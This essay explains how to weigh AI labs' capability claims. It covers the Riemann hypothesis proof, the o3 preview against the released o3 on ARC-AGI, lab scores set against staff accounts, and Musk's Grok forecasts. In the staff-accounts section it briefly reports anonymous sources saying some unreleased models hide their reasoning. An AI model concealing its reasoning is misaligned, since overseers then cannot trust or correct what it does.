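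Some developers publish the number of problems they tried. *Who verifies the verifier?* discusses a Google DeepMind paper whose agent worked on a stated set of 353 Erdős problems, so readers can calculate a success rate. OpenAI's October release is harder to interpret. Williams counts 706 significant results, Novaknown counts 722 papers and the Quanta report counts 377 results, presumably because they count different things. Readers can't calculate a success rate from any of these figures without knowing how many problems OpenAI's model attempted.

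The objection that a lab may have selected an easy problem is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis than for an obscure problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that sceptics could previously ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that people had named this one in advance more often than any other. A lab that searched through 500 problems for an easy one would be unlikely to find that it was the most famous problem in mathematics. Anthropic could still have made many attempts at this problem, and the August failure shows that it had made at least one.

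A success is just as real if other attempts failed. When a computer can check the answers, a lab can rerun a model with a 1% success rate until it succeeds, which takes about 100 attempts on average. The failures affect the cost and how well we can predict what will happen next from the success. Mowshowitz relays that after the proof, the probability on betting markets that someone would resolve P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. He thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

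### The o3 preview and the o3 that went on sale

An independent tester can publish failures as well as successes and report how many attempts each score took. But the results of testing an unreleased model may not apply to the model that customers later get, and OpenAI's o3 is the best-documented case of this.

In December 2024, four months before releasing o3, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of the model on ARC-AGI, its set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that the preview solved 75.7% of 100 private tasks with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The token counts ARC Prize published work out to about 335,000 per task for the lower score and 57 million for the higher one.

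The model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives it 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned no answer for 7 of the 100 tasks. ARC Prize counted these as wrong, but getting all of them right would have raised the score only to 60%. A later ARC Prize table gives 60.8% at the high setting. A forecast that the product would match the preview's 75.7% would have been 15 to 35 points too high, depending on the setting.

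OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and did not offer the preview's level of inference compute. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training tasks but did not train the released model on them directly. The released model could read images and had extra training for chat and other products. With so many changes at once, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each one lowered the ARC-AGI score.

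The difference in cost was even larger. ARC Prize lists the released model at $0.50 per task on the high setting. OpenAI never sold the preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its cost using another model's price. Its estimates for the cheaper preview run have ranged from $26 to $200 per task, at least 50 times the cost of the released model. ARC Prize says it could pay a person about $5 to solve the same task.

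ARC Prize also left a misleadingly high score off its leaderboard. When it first tested the released o3 at the high setting, the model answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. That seems better than the preview's 75.7%, but the model tended to return answers to the easier tasks first, and 82% of 37 is only about 30 correct answers.

Even so, the December test correctly showed that the new training method, with enough inference compute, could do something earlier models could not. But OpenAI had some control over what the public learned. It chose to have the preview tested and directed ARC Prize to use two levels of compute, and the results came out at an OpenAI event. A lab that expected a poor score could have chosen not to offer its model for testing.

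### Lab scores and staff accounts

A lab's own score is most useful for comparing the lab's own models. Anthropic had good reason to test its unreleased November model and Fable 5.2 the same way, and outsiders can judge whether Fable 5.2 is as far ahead of older Claude models as Anthropic's index suggests. The 6.9-point gap between the November model and Fable 5.2 is therefore a fairly credible measure of their relative strength. Comparisons with other companies' models are less credible, because Anthropic gave its own models a better set-up. METR's report on Anthropic is somewhat stronger evidence than the lab's own score, because METR saw data that the public did not.

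Anonymous staff know things that no score captures, but outsiders can't question them. More than two dozen people told Mills that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones. The number of sources strengthens the claim only if they saw different things, rather than the same demonstration. Kaplan's figures, published ten days later, supported the claim that the unreleased models were more powerful, but whether 6.9 points, or about three months of recent progress, counts as "far more powerful" is a matter of opinion. Outsiders have no similar check on the sources' more worrying claim that some models hide their reasoning.

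### Musk's statements about Grok

Elon Musk, whose company xAI develops the Grok models, often compares unreleased versions with competitors' products. In June 2026 he called the coming Grok 4.5 a reliable workhorse in the same league as Claude Opus, according to Jin's *«Grok 4.5 будет ощущаться как гигантское обновление»* (2026). When it launched on 8 July, he claimed it was close to Opus 4.8 but faster and cheaper, according to 钛媒体's *Grok 4.5和Claude 4.8，在我电脑里“打”起来了*.

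By September Musk was talking about the next three versions of Grok. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) quotes him as saying that he expected a clear improvement from Grok 4.8, that Grok 4.9 might match GPT-6 Astra or Fable, and that Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. When someone asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most tasks), he answered that AGI would be Grok 5. He had also said that Grok 4.8 would finish training that week.

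Eight weeks later, on 10 November, Grok 4.8 was still unreleased, and Musk said it was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He predicted that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The admission deserves more weight than the prediction. Musk had presumably seen test results for Grok 4.8, and saying it trailed a competitor did not obviously help him sell it. His prediction was about a model that might not have finished training, and he had the most to gain if people believed it.

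The November prediction is at least more precise than the September one, because it names a competitor and implies a date between 10 January and 10 February 2027. It doesn't name a benchmark, so people could still disagree about whether it came true. It is also less ambitious than it seems, because Grok 5 could overtake Opus 5.5 on schedule and still trail Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 the day before Musk spoke, and it scores 2 points higher than Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's index.

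### Motives to overstate and to understate

Labs have reason to make their models sound strong, because investors, customers and recruits prefer the company that seems to be ahead. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), and Alpöge announced his proof the next day. The timing looks suspicious, but a company that wanted to raise its share price would have done better to announce the proof before selling the shares. Alpöge's timeline puts the final result on 16 November. He wrote that the timing was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leaders. The constraint may have been the share sale, though he didn't say so explicitly.

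Anthropic's motives don't affect whether the proof is correct, but they could have affected what Anthropic left out, such as failed attempts and costs. Motives matter most for claims that nobody can check, so Musk's interest in Grok 5 matters more than Anthropic's interest in the Riemann hypothesis.

Labs may also exaggerate to influence the law. A company that wants strict rules for frontier AI has a reason to describe its internal models as powerful and hard to control, while a company that opposes such rules has a reason to call similar models ordinary tools. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for new limits when they published their losses.

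Labs can get away with understating a model's abilities more easily than overstating them, because they can run a weak test or say nothing. A lab could report a modest score without lying if it allowed few attempts or used a poor harness. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points between two harnesses. Understating can also benefit a lab, because stronger models attract more attention from regulators and may need more safeguards under the lab's own policies, and because secrecy protects a lead. Even Musk's admission about Grok 4.8 could have been useful to him, since low expectations make the next release look better.

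For these reasons, a lab's silence is poor evidence that it has nothing new. Yudkowsky says that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035. Alpöge was then within days of finishing one. Mowshowitz also describes someone asking Claude how likely a proof was within a 40-day window, to which it answered 0.05%. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was to ignore why anyone would ask such a specific question, since the most likely reason was that a proof already existed.

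### Questions to ask

- Can someone outside the lab check the result without access to the model, and has anyone done so?
- Which version of the model produced it, and will customers get that version with the same inference compute?
- How many problems and attempts did the lab try, and did it name the target in advance?
- How much did the computing cost, and what did people contribute?
- Who chose the test and the set-up, and had the model trained on similar tasks?
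- If the claim is a prediction, what result would prove it wrong, and by what date?
- What does the speaker gain if people believe the claim, and would we have heard about a failure?
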